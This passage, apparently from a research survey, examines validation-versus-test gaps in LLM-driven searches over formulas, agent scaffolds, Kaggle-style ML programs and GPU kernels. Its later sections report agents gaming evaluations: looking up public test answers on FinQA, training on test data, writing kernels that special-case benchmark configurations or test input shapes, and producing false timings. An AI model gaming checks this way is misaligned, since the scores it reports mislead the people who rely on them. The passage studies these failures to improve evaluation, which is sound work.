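In equation discovery, the program is a formula and the evaluator measures how closely its predictions match the data. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) replaced a single error for the whole formula with a separate score for each term.

Their system, IGSR, builds formulas as weighted sums. The language model proposes terms such as x², log(x) or a product of two inputs, and the evaluator fits the weights on training data. It then measures each term's influence on separate data:

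influence = error without the term − error of the full formula.

A term's influence is the increase in squared error when the evaluator removes that term and keeps the other weights fixed. For example, if the full formula has a squared error of 0.10 and removing one term raises it to 0.25, that term's influence is 0.15. IGSR keeps the six most influential terms and gives the language model a list of which terms it kept and dropped.

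As in Bi-EZP, the search uses what Saveliev and colleagues call the validation set to select which terms to keep. It also uses each formula's total error on that set to select which formulas to develop further. A run can score up to 150 formulas this way (30 expansions with five new formulas each). Saveliev and colleagues report that a separate check found no overfitting from this reuse. The search has less opportunity to overfit than a search over long programs because it scores a small number of formulas, each limited to six terms.

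In an ablation on a simulated lung cancer data set, researchers tested how much scoring each term helps. They ran each version 25 times and measured error on test data, scaled for comparison.

| Version | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Influence scores and tree search | 0.0008 |
| Tree search without influence scores | 0.29 |
| Influence scores without tree search | 0.63 |
| Neither | 4.85 |

Removing the influence scores raised the average error more than 300-fold, to 0.29. However, the 95% interval is plus or minus 0.64, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of that average. Removing the scores also changed how terms were dropped. In the full system, a fixed rule drops the least influential terms, while in the version without influence scores, a language model saw the total error and chose which terms to drop. The result therefore supports using detailed scores and a fixed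 rule together, but doesn't show how much each contributed. Both versions used held-out error, so the ablation provides no evidence on whether held-out data guide a search better than training data.

### Errors beyond the training range

Held-out data from the same range as the training data can miss faults that appear only outside that range. The lung cancer simulation is a clear example because its true equations are known. They have seven terms in total, including two for the effect of radiotherapy. One is proportional to the dose and the other to the dose squared.

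IGSR found the linear radiotherapy term in all 25 runs and the squared term in none. The simulated doses went only up to 2 units, where the squared term is a fifth as large as the linear one. Saveliev and colleagues consider its contribution negligible in this range. At a dose of 10 units, though, the two terms would be equal, so a formula without the squared term would capture only half the effect. More data with doses up to 2 units would make the estimate more precise but would do little to help the search find the squared term.

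A similar problem affected the formula for tumour growth. In 12 runs, IGSR found the true term, x log(x), where x is the tumour's volume. In the other 13, it used the square root and the logarithm of x instead. This substitute fit the data fairly closely, with a held-out error of about 0.023, compared with less than 0.001 for the true form. But the two forms grow at very different rates, so their predictions for much larger tumours would diverge.

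The LLM-SRBench benchmark measures this kind of failure with separate tests inside and outside the range of the training data. Saveliev and colleagues ran seven methods on 128 of its problems, using the same language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and the same limit on generated and processed text. The methods included LLM-SR, which evolves formulas as programs and gives each a single score, and in-context learning, which shows the language model its earlier formulas without influence scores. The table gives each method's average rank by error, where 1 is best.

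| Method | Rank inside the training range | Rank beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| IGSR | 1.35 | 1.77 |
| LLM-SR | 3.71 | 3.92 |
| In-context learning | 3.91 | 4.60 |

IGSR kept most of its lead over LLM-SR beyond the training range, so its advantage was not just a closer fit within that range. The ranks don't show how much the errors grew, because they would stay the same if every method's error grew a hundredfold. The two methods also differ in the form of their equations, their search method and their feedback, so the comparison can't show that using held-out error is the reason IGSR extrapolates better.

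The language model that proposes candidates can also affect the results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) used one search procedure with several language models to find equations for physical systems that change over time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 reached lower errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning. Since the procedure was the same, the language models probably account for most of the difference.

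Song and colleagues also ran PySR, a widely used system that evolves formulas without a language model. Its errors were much higher than those of the language-model searches, especially beyond the training range. The language-model searches may have done better because language models tend to propose forms that are common in science, which are more likely to remain accurate outside the data. Random edits don't favor such forms, so many of the formulas they produce may fit the measured points equally well but be inaccurate elsewhere. But PySR also uses a different search procedure, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the proposals.

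## Measurements of validation scores against test scores in agent and model design

Some program searches produce code that trains a machine-learning model or makes a chain of calls to a language model. Direct measurements of the generalization gap in these searches range from almost no gap to drops of more than 10%. Papers in this area usually call the data used to compute the winning score a validation set, even when scores on that data also guided the search and it thus served as a training set.

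### Searching for chains of model calls

An agentic scaffold is a program that answers a question by calling a language model several times. For example, it might ask the model for a solution, then a critique, then a revised answer. A search proposes many scaffolds, tests them on questions with known answers and returns the most accurate one. Writing a scaffold is cheap, but testing one typically costs $1 to $10, so researchers test each on few questions.

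In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) measured how well scaffolds chosen this way perform on new questions. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, which has 30 questions a year. They selected scaffolds on the 2024 questions and tested them on the 2025 questions. Each scaffold could call OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times to answer a question. During the search, the evaluator ran each scaffold three times on all 30 questions, so each selection score was an average over 90 answers.

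Gideoni and colleagues compared three search methods. ADAS and ShinkaEvolve both give a language model earlier scaffolds and ask for new ones. ADAS ran for 30 generations, with up to 90 evaluations because it can retest a scaffold after debugging it. ShinkaEvolve ran for 75 generations, about 60 of which led to an evaluation. Random sampling repeats the same prompt, tests 50 working scaffolds and returns the best. For comparison, the researchers also wrote two scaffolds by hand, which ask the model the same question five or ten times and return the most common answer.

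All three searches returned scaffolds whose accuracy was more than 10% lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions. The accuracy of the two majority-vote scaffolds fell by about 5%, and on the 2025 questions both beat every scaffold from the searches.

Gideoni and colleagues think the 2025 questions are probably harder, which would lower every scaffold's accuracy. The drop for the two majority-voting scaffolds gives an estimate of this effect, because nobody had picked them from a large field by their 2024 scores. By this estimate, difficulty would explain about half of the drop for the searched scaffolds. The estimate is rough because harder questions might affect a complicated scaffold more than a simple one.

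The drop for random sampling helps to explain the other half. Random sampling never used a score to write a new scaffold, so the 2024 questions were a true validation set, and adaptive reuse can't have inflated the winner's score. Selection bias alone could have inflated it. For the five-vote scaffold, Gideoni and colleagues estimate that accuracy on the 2025 questions would have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points if the evaluator ran it about 60 times. With three runs, that becomes about 2.2 points. If 50 equally good scaffolds all had this much noise, the selection-bias formula implies that the best score would be about 5 points too high on average. This is close to the part of the drop that difficulty doesn't explain.

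### Running the winners again

Gideoni and colleagues then ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on each year's questions. Every searched scaffold was less accurate on the 2024 questions than the search had reported. The search had used the same questions, so its scores were inflated by luck in the language model's answers, which vary from run to run.

Repeated runs remove only this kind of luck. A scaffold may also happen to suit the 30 questions from 2024, and it will keep that advantage no matter how often the evaluator repeats them. Detecting that advantage requires new questions of the same difficulty, and the 2025 competition questions may have been easier or harder.

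With three runs, random sampling looked like the best of the three searches, but with ten, Gideoni and colleagues found no clear difference between it and ShinkaEvolve. The probability of improvement, which is the chance that a ShinkaEvolve run scores higher than a random sampling run (counting a tie as half), was 0.49. Using scores to guide the search therefore brought no detectable benefit here, perhaps because the scores were too noisy to show which scaffolds were worth building on.

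Even with ten runs, the standard deviation is more than one percentage point. Gideoni and colleagues recommend reporting final results on at least 300 answers, or more for noisier tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

### Evaluation cascades

Running every scaffold 60 times would cost over 20 times as much as running it three times. An evaluation cascade is a cheaper way to reduce noise. The evaluator first tests every candidate on a small sample, drops the clearly poor ones, then retests the promising ones on a larger sample.

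For example, suppose a search tests 50 scaffolds three times on 30 questions, then tests the best five another ten times. This takes 6,000 answers, compared with 15,000 for testing all 50 scaffolds ten times. At the noise level above, choosing among five equally good finalists by their new scores alone gives a bias of about 1.4 points instead of 5 points. Averaging in the first-round scores would bring back part of the original bias, because the finalists advanced partly by luck. A cascade can also discard a good scaffold that was unlucky in the first round.

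Gideoni and colleagues introduced the probability of dominance to compare the finalists. It extends the probability of improvement to more than two candidates. Each draw picks one recorded score at random for every finalist, and a scaffold's probability of dominance is estimated as the share of draws in which its score is the highest, with ties divided evenly. Five equally good scaffolds would each have a probability of about 20%, so a small lead in average accuracy doesn't look like a clear win.

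This measure compares single runs, so more data make the estimate more precise but don't move it towards 100%. If one scaffold is truly one point better than another, and single runs of each have a standard deviation of about 4 points, the probability that a run of the better scaffold beats a run of the other stays near 57% however many runs the evaluator makes. The measure is therefore a cautious estimate of how much a difference matters in practice, rather than a test of whether a difference exists.

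With a cascade and this measure, random sampling found a better scaffold, and its advantage carried over to the 2025 questions. Better selection recovered the accuracy that noisy selection had lost, but the new scaffold still did no better than the ten-vote scaffold, which a person can write in a few lines. Its probability of beating that scaffold on the 2025 questions was 49.5%. Gideoni and colleagues don't prescribe a fixed number of stages or questions, but they advise stricter cascades as the number of candidates grows, since some candidate is then more likely to score well by luck.

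### Kaggle competitions and the choice of a final model

OpenAI's MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given set of data. The agent receives the task description and labelled training data, writes programs that train models, and submits predictions for test data whose labels it can't see. It earns a medal if its score would have won one in the original competition. The tasks fall into three levels of complexity, and a smaller version, MLE-bench Lite, has the 22 easiest (*AutoMLGen*, 2025).

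Agents have improved quickly on this benchmark. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 of the 75 competitions (76.0%), with 48 hours per task. Published results are hard to compare because other agents had 12 or 24 hours and used different language models and hardware.

An agent may write many programs for one competition and must choose one without knowing the test scores. In older systems, each program sets aside part of the labelled data, computes its own score on that part and outputs the result. The search uses these self-reported scores to decide which programs to improve and to choose the final one.

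*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared several search methods of this kind. The best combination raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. The paper also included an oracle experiment, which chose the final program by its test score instead of its validation score. This raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers. The searches had often produced a medal-winning program but returned a different one. The loss from choosing by validation score was about as large as the gain from the best search method.

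No agent could achieve the full 9 to 13 points. The oracle needs the test labels, and luck in the test data also raises its score. If two programs are equally good, the oracle always picks the one that happened to do better on the test instances. Even an agent that knew the true quality of every program couldn't do that.

The oracle result is an upper bound only on the gain from choosing better among programs the search has already written. More reliable scores could also guide the search towards better programs, and the bound does not apply to that gain.

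### AIRA2: fixed data and hidden labels

Hambardzumyan and colleagues name several possible causes of the gap between validation and test scores. Agents may game the scores they report. Using the same data to guide the search and choose the winner may cause overfitting. The scoring code may contain a bug, or the system may misread a score in a program's output. Finally, each program may split the data at random, so a mediocre program can score highest because its split is easy.

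One bug from an MLE-bench run gave a perfect score to every possible set of predictions. The task was to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer, or whether they would tie. The agent's program stored the true answers as text, such as "winner_model_a", but set the scoring function to use the labels 0, 1 and 2. Because the text didn't match these labels, the function returned an error of exactly 0. A search that keeps the best-scoring program would select this one and never replace it. Scoring the program on validation data wouldn't reveal the bug if the same scoring code were used.

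AIRA2 prevents such errors with a procedure that Hambardzumyan and colleagues call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search begins, the system divides the labelled data once at random into three parts:

- Agents can see 80% of the data, with labels, and use it to fit their models.
- Another 10%, the search set, provides the selection score. Trusted code calculates it in a separate container, and agents see the score but not the labels.
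- The last 10% is a true validation set, which the system uses only to choose the program it returns.

AIRA2 ran three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions, for 72 hours per run. It used eight graphics processors in parallel, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview wrote the programs. The main measure was percentile rank, which is 100 for first place on the competition's leaderboard and 0 for last. The table gives the average percentile rank for the full system and for two versions that each lack one component.

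| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Self-reported scores on changing splits | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Independent attempts, with no parents | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Replacing self-reported scores with the new procedure raised the average rank by 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 points at 72 hours. The text of the paper gives 13.0 and 18.4 without explaining the difference, but both sets of gains are several times the standard errors of about 4 points. However, the procedure let agents fit their models to only 80% of the labelled data, and the system did not retrain the winner on the rest. In the 2006 genetic programming experiments, setting aside a third of the training data for validation had not reliably improved accuracy.

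### Was it overfitting?

The comparison with self-reported scores changes several things at once: who calculates the score, whether the split stays fixed, whether the labels are hidden, and whether the final program is chosen on separate data. It therefore can't show which of these mattered most, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran a narrower test for overfitting. They kept the new procedure but chose the final program by its score on the search set, which had guided the search. This did only marginally worse than choosing on the unseen validation set, and test performance kept improving for the full 72 hours either way.

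If programs had badly overfitted the search set, selecting them on the separate validation set should have produced clearly better ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, rather than memorised data, caused the decline in performance that earlier researchers saw in long searches. An oracle that chose programs by test score would have gained only about 4 more percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72 hours, and some of that gain would be due to chance in the test scores.

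The figures in the table also fit this conclusion. Overfitting through repeated use should be small at first and grow as the search tests more programs. The new procedure was already 16.5 points ahead after three hours, so most of the benefit must have come from something else.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues count two different problems as noise. One is selection bias from lucky splits, which larger samples or a fixed split would reduce. The other is a faulty evaluator, such as a bug that always returns a perfect score, which larger samples wouldn't fix. The medal counts suggest that such evaluator failures were important. At 24 hours, the full system won gold in 32.2% of runs and the version with self-reported scores in 30.7%, although their average percentile ranks were 15 points apart. This would make sense if self-reported scores worked well in some competitions and led to a very poor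 choice in others. The standard errors for the gold rates are about 5 points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

A fixed split makes comparisons more reliable because the programs share much of the error in their scores, but it also gives the search more chances to overfit the same data. For searches of this length, the better comparisons evidently outweighed the added risk. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

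Their overfitting test also concerns only the quality of the program returned. If repeated use inflated the scores of all the leading programs by a similar amount, the search would still choose well, but the winning score would be too high. The paper compares the test results of different selection rules, whereas measuring this inflation would require comparing the winner's search-set and test-set scores.

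The last row of the table shows how much the search gained from building on earlier programs. Independent attempts fell 7.8 points behind the full system at 24 hours and 10.8 at 72. Gideoni and colleagues found no such benefit for scaffolds, and little for MLE-bench agents with self-reported scores. In six of ten competitions, a simple method that revised randomly chosen working programs matched or beat AIDE, an agent that tries to improve its best-scoring program. One explanation is that guidance from scores helps only when the scores are reliable. The experiments can't confirm this, because they used different tasks and the independent attempts in AIRA2 lacked both access to earlier code and guidance from scores.

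### Smaller gaps under a shared evaluator

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between validation and test scores for six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each agent ran three times per task, with 100 experiments per run and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the language model. A common framework ran every experiment and showed the agent only validation scores. At the end, it computed a test score once, for the program with the best validation score.

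Zou and colleagues expressed each improvement over the starting program as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. The average difference between the validation and test improvements ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent. The average test improvements were between 0.13 and 0.19, so the difference was 13 to 30% of the test improvement.

These figures don't measure overfitting, because Zou and colleagues ignored the direction of each difference, so a run that improved more on the test data than in validation counts the same as one that improved less. They found no significant link between the size of the gap and final performance. This is weak evidence about whether the gap is harmful, because runs with larger improvements also have more room for a large gap.

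### Strategies that fit into a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues measured even smaller gaps. On their five classification tasks, final validation and held-out accuracies differed by 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points when agents learned only whether a model beat the best so far. In a separate condition, agents that received full numerical scores for up to several hundred rounds showed no overfitting on any of the eight data sets. Both conditions used the held-out data only for testing.

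They think this happens because a successful strategy usually has a short description. A language model might need hundreds of experiments to find a good training recipe, but the recipe often consists of a few familiar choices, such as the number of layers, the optimiser and the batch size. A short description can contain little information about the validation data, so the strategy can't depend much on the quirks of that data.

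The experiment to test this used three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus in different roles. An explorer improved a model using validation scores. A compressor then described the explorer's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A reproducer tried to build an equally good model from this description and the training data, without access to validation scores or the explorer's code.

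Any information from the validation set had to pass through the short prompt, so the finite-class bound applies, with the number of possible prompts in place of the number of programs. There are at most V^(B+1) prompts of up to B tokens from a vocabulary of V. With a 32-token limit, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, the reproduced model's validation error is within about 20 percentage points of its true error for 5,000 instances, and within about 6 for 50,000. The bound is loose because it allows for every string of tokens, including nonsense, and it covers only the reproducer's model. A close match is evidence that the explorer's strategy was simple, but it doesn't guarantee the explorer's own score.

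The experiments support the explanation more strongly than the bound does. The reproducers were tested at 41 points where the explorer had set a new best score. With 32-token prompts, their models came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of the 41. With an empty prompt, they did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices. A 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce its result, but performance fell sharply with eight tokens, which left no room for the batch size and two other settings.

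Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the explanation fail by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs. For several tasks, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. Validation results were more than 10% better than held-out results at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the explorer had trained on the validation examples. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match any of these 38 results. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so failure to reproduce a result was a good warning sign of overfitting but not proof of it.

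This test covered a relatively easy case. A reproducer without the validation examples can't train on them, even if the prompt says to. The failures therefore show that a fresh attempt without the validation data can detect one flagrant kind of overfitting. They don't show that overfitted strategies need long descriptions, because "train on the validation set" is a very short instruction. A search that slowly fits a small data set through its scores alone would be harder to detect.

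The size of the validation sets may also explain much of the result. Seven of the tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation instances, and the eighth had 5 million tokens. With 5,000 instances, the standard deviation of a measured accuracy is at most 0.7 percentage points. Selecting the best of several hundred equally good models with independent errors would then overstate its accuracy by only about 2 points, and by less if the models were tested on the same instances. Large validation sets and simple strategies would both produce small gaps. The ordinary searches did not vary the size of the validation set, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

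The language model may also have seen some validation data during its original training, and that information would bypass the short prompt. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and very short prompts did worse, but they acknowledge that newly collected data would be a better test.

### Noise, reuse and faulty metrics

These studies seem to give different reasons why the winning scores are too high, mostly because they measured different things. Gideoni and colleagues had a selection score based on only 30 questions and a model whose answers varied from run to run, so noise alone could produce a gap of several points. In the older MLE-bench agents, each program used its own split and scoring code, so a lucky split or a bug could determine the winner. Bertran and colleagues had a fixed evaluator and thousands of validation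 instances, so neither was likely to have much effect.

None of the studies found that adaptive reuse did much harm when a fixed evaluator scored every program and the agents couldn't see the validation labels, although the worst-case bounds allow far more inflation. In a 2019 analysis of human competitors, cited by Bertran and colleagues, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public leaderboards of over 100 Kaggle competitions with the final results and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle, like AIRA2, calculates the scores itself on data whose labels competitors can't see.

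The evidence doesn't cover the searches most at risk. Adaptive reuse should be worst when a search tests a very large number of programs on a very small data set, as in FunSearch's bin-packing search. Bertran and colleagues ran at most several hundred rounds on large data sets, and AIRA2 was limited by the hours it takes to train models. Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues of searches for model settings. Overfitting to the validation scores was common in those searches and usually mild, but it was sometimes bad enough that the search chose worse settings than the defaults.

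Separating the causes of a gap between validation and test scores would require scoring the winning program several times. Running it again on the same instances shows how much of the gap came from random variation between runs. Scoring it with trusted code reveals faulty metrics. Scoring it on new instances of equal difficulty shows how much the score depended on the original sample. Testing whether adaptive reuse of that sample caused the dependence would also require a search that tests the same number of programs without using their scores to write new ones. Gideoni and colleagues came closest to this design with random sampling and repeated runs, but they lacked a second set of questions known to be equally hard.

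### When the test answers are public

A result can be untrustworthy even when the gap between validation and test scores is small. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They read the code of all the solutions and found that six of the 11 used sound methods, mostly on tasks where the agent had to train a model from scratch, while the other five had some unfair advantage.

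In the clearest case, FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original data from the internet, extracted the correct answers and built a table to look them up. Its program scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best published method. On WSC, a language task, all three runs that beat the published record had trained on examples that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set.

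Hiding the labels inside the evaluator couldn't prevent programs from looking up the answers, because the same labels were available elsewhere. A separate test set didn't expose the lookup, because a program that looks up the answers can score equally well on the search, validation and test data, so its generalization gap may be zero.

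## Audits of what the winning programs do

A test score can show that a gain failed to carry over to new data, but not why. To find the cause, someone has to read the winning program, run it on carefully chosen cases, or both. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found the answer lookup in AIRA2's FinQA result only by reading the code.

### GPU programs with one hidden case

A detailed audit also covered the GPU benchmark that Gallego used to illustrate the bound on repeated scoring. Gallego ran 65 searches for faster GPU programs, known as kernels, on an Apple M1 Pro chip. The tasks came from Metal-Sci, a suite of ten scientific computing tasks such as simulating waves, and Metal-ZK, a suite of 12 cryptography tasks. Three language models wrote the kernels: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

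Each search started from a working seed kernel and ran for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the language model received the task description, the current best kernel and the latest results, and wrote one new kernel. The evaluator ran it on three configurations, often three sizes of the same problem, and expressed each speed as a fraction of the hardware's limit. The selection score was the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any output was wrong. The new kernel replaced the current best only if it scored higher.

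Each task also had one held-out configuration that the search never ran, with a new size, different cryptographic parameters or a different data distribution. After the last round, the evaluator scored the final incumbent on this configuration. This was a fair test because the task descriptions required kernels to work for any parameter values.

In 53 of the 65 searches, the final kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed on the measured configurations. Gallego counted such a win as transferring if the kernel was also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed on the held-out configuration. Of the 53 wins, 37 transferred and 16 (30%) did not. On the held-out configuration, ten of the 16 were slower than the seed, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong output.

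Timing noise can't explain the larger drops. Gallego re-timed the seed kernels for four tasks. Repeated scores varied by less than 1% on three of them and by about 10% on the fourth, where each run took about a millisecond or less.

Because the threshold for transfer is low, many kernels passed despite losing part of their speedup. On one cryptographic task, Opus 4.7's kernel was 44 times as fast as the seed on the measured configuration and 4.8 times as fast on the held-out one. On another, its speedup fell from 8.36 times to 1.18 times. Both count as transfers, so the 30% includes only wins that lost nearly all of their speedup or produced wrong results.

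### Why 16 gains disappeared

Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 examined the code and per-configuration results for all 16 failures and assigned each a cause. Gallego reviewed the assigned causes. The table gives one example of each cause, with speeds relative to the seed.

| Cause | Wins | Example | Measured speed | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning only the measured case | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
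| Wrong results on the unmeasured case | 2 | Random sampling, Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | Wrong output |
| Reliance on the statistics of the measured data | 3 | Adding points into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No headroom left | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The nine kernels tuned only for the measured case are examples of configuration fingerprinting. GPT-5.5's Fourier transform chose its method by size and used a far slower one for the held-out size. Most of these kernels contain a visible test of this kind, but one has none. On a task that multiplies numbers in a binary system, Opus 4.7 sped up a shared routine by giving each thread a small lookup table. The measured configurations use the routine three times per thread, but the held-out one uses it 15 times. With 15 uses, the tables no longer fit in the chip's fastest memory, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the seed's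 speed. Nothing in the code mentions a particular configuration, so a reader could easily miss the problem without running the kernel.

The kernels that gave wrong results had faults in code that the search never ran. Opus 4.7 wrote versions of the sampling kernel for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent every other case to the 32-dimensional version, including the held-out case, which had 24 dimensions. On a cryptographic task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for a second number system with a constant that was off by 5 in about 9 billion. None of the measured configurations used that number system, so the kernel still scored 36.5 times the seed's speed. GPT-5.5 used the right constant on the same task, and its kernel was 27.2 times as fast as the seed on the held-out case.

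Three kernels relied on the statistics of the measured data. In the bucket task, the measured data spread the points evenly across the buckets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel assigned each bucket to a single worker. In the held-out data, about 38% of the points went into one bucket, and one worker had to process them in sequence. This fault doesn't involve a branch on a parameter, so searching the code for special cases would not find it.

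One of the three, Opus 4.7's kernel for a model of magnetism, was already slower than the seed in the measured results, running at 0.96 times its speed on both of the larger grids. Its overall score, a geometric mean, was still 1.13 times the seed's, so it must have been about 1.57 times as fast on the smallest grid. That gain outweighed the two small losses. On the held-out grid, whose size was between those of the two larger ones, the kernel ran at 0.94 times the seed's speed.

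The two cases with no room for further speedup were harmless. Opus 4.7's wave kernel gained its speed on the smallest grid. On the held-out grid, both the seed and the winner ran at 97% of the hardware's limit, so no kernel could have been 1.05 times as fast as the seed. Without these two cases, the failure rate would be 14 in 53, or 26%.

### The sumcheck kernel

Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs. In simplified form, the kernel multiplies matching entries from d tables of numbers and adds up the products, all modulo a prime. The three measured configurations each have two tables and use the same prime. The held-out configuration has three tables and a smaller prime.

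In round 4, Opus 4.7 added a branch for d = 2 that needs only three multiplications per pair of entries and no loop. Every other value of d goes through a general loop. The model's explanation was "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". The task description required the kernel to read d at run time, which it did before branching on the value.

The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the seed on the measured configurations but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one. Its output was correct in both cases, so it would have passed a held-out test that checked only correctness. GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task was faster than the seed in both cases, running 10.1 times as fast on the measured configurations and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out one.

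The held-out configuration changes both the number of tables and the prime, so the 0.90 alone doesn't show which change caused the slowdown. When Gallego repeated the search with Opus 4.7, the new winner had no branch for two tables. It ran at 5.3 times the seed's speed where the search measured it, but still at only 0.89 times on the held-out configuration. This kernel had a faster multiplication routine for the measured prime and kept the seed's routine for the other one. In further tests, it ran at 3.7 to 11 times the seed's speed with the measured prime and at 0.85 to 1.17 times with the other, so the gap came from the prime. The prime may therefore have contributed to the original failure too, although the branch on d is easier to spot.

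### Held-out cases named in the task description

Three of the 12 cryptography task descriptions mistakenly identified the held-out configuration. Four winning kernels had a separate branch for it, and all four count among the 37 transfers. The description of one task, from the encryption standard Kyber, gave the modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps around) as "3329 or 8380417", but the search measured kernels only on 3329. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each value, and its kernel was 4.08 times as fast as the seed on the held-out modulus. That speedup is real, but it isn't evidence of how the kernel would handle a third modulus.

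To test whether the descriptions caused these branches, Gallego ran 18 new searches, one for each combination of the three tasks, three language models and two versions of the description. One version identified the held-out configuration and the other redacted it, but the measurements were the same. Four of the nine winners had a dedicated branch for the held-out configuration when the description identified it, and one of nine did when it was redacted. GPT-5.5 wrote that one, which had code for a range of hash widths, including the held-out width of 32 bytes, a standard size. The code was tuned for every width, and the kernel transferred.

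A drop from four special branches to one in nine pairs is weak evidence by itself, but the contents of the branches strengthen it. Unusual held-out values such as 8380417 appeared only when the description had included them, so disclosing them caused some of the branches.

Disclosure's effect on transfer is much less clear. Seven of the nine kernels transferred with disclosure, and eight of the nine transferred without it. Gallego points to GPT-5.5 on Kyber, where the held-out speed was 2.31 times the seed's with disclosure and 0.68 times without it. But the other two models did better without disclosure. The original searches also provide a second set of results with the same disclosed description.

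| Model | Original search, disclosed | New search, disclosed | New search, redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.21 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.96 | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.08 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

The experiment ran only one new search per condition, so it can't establish that disclosure was the reason GPT-5.5's kernel transferred. Two searches with the same model and description could differ as much as searches with different descriptions.

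### How far the audit can be trusted

Claude Fable 5 graded the kernels using a written rubric. It had to cite specific code and measurements for each grade, and Gallego verified the citations. A second language-model grader, which did not see the first grades, examined the same 21 cases: the 16 failures and five kernels with code for disclosed configurations. The two graders agreed on the exact cause in 15 cases and on whether the cause was harmless in 18.

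The hardest distinction to make was between overfitting and noise. Two of Opus 4.7's physics kernels ran at 0.94 and 0.97 times the seed's speed on the held-out grids. The second grader attributed both slowdowns to noise, but Gallego still classified them as relying on the statistics of the measured data. These judgements don't affect the total of 16 failures, which comes from the speed and correctness tests.

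All the results come from one chip, with one search for each combination of task and model. Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 20% to 44%, but several wins share a task, so the uncertainty is probably larger. All three companies have since released newer models, which may write special cases at different rates.

Gallego repeated three of the Opus 4.7 searches, including the sumcheck one. One of the original searches had produced a kernel that transferred, and its repeat did too, at almost the same speed. In the binary multiplication task, the first winner had run at 0.34 times the seed's speed on the held-out case, and the new search found no improvement. Chance in the model's proposals can therefore determine whether a search produces a winner and how that winner fails.

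### Special cases without a search loop

Gallego attributes the fingerprinting to selection pressure, since no prompt asked for it. However, the experiment had no comparison in which the models wrote kernels without feedback, and other evidence suggests that models sometimes write special cases even then. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to speed up 250 GPU programs without feedback, and kept the fastest correct result from five attempts per problem.

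One of the problems was to compute ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs are all between 0 and 1, so the correct output is always the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the same shape as the test data. It passed the standard test with a reported 374-fold speedup. The model can't have learned this trick from selection, because it was never given a score. But choosing the fastest of five attempts favours such a kernel whenever one appears, and a longer search would also build on it.

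Zhang and colleagues re-tested the kernels on inputs that they had enlarged, shrunk or made negative. They also sped up the baseline, the standard library PyTorch, by turning on a hardware feature that users can enable with a single setting. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from the fairer baseline, and even a careful reading of the kernels would not have revealed that the original one was slow. On problems that chain several operations together, the faster baseline lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85.

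The two audits also differ on what counts as a fault. Zhang and colleagues never changed the input shapes, because they regard tuning a kernel to a known shape as legitimate. Gallego's tasks required kernels to handle any size, so tuning for one size at the expense of others counted as a failure, even though the same kernel could pass Zhang's audit.

Agents can also exploit the measurement directly. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 agent-written kernels, or 14.5% of submissions, for faults such as reduced precision and false timings.

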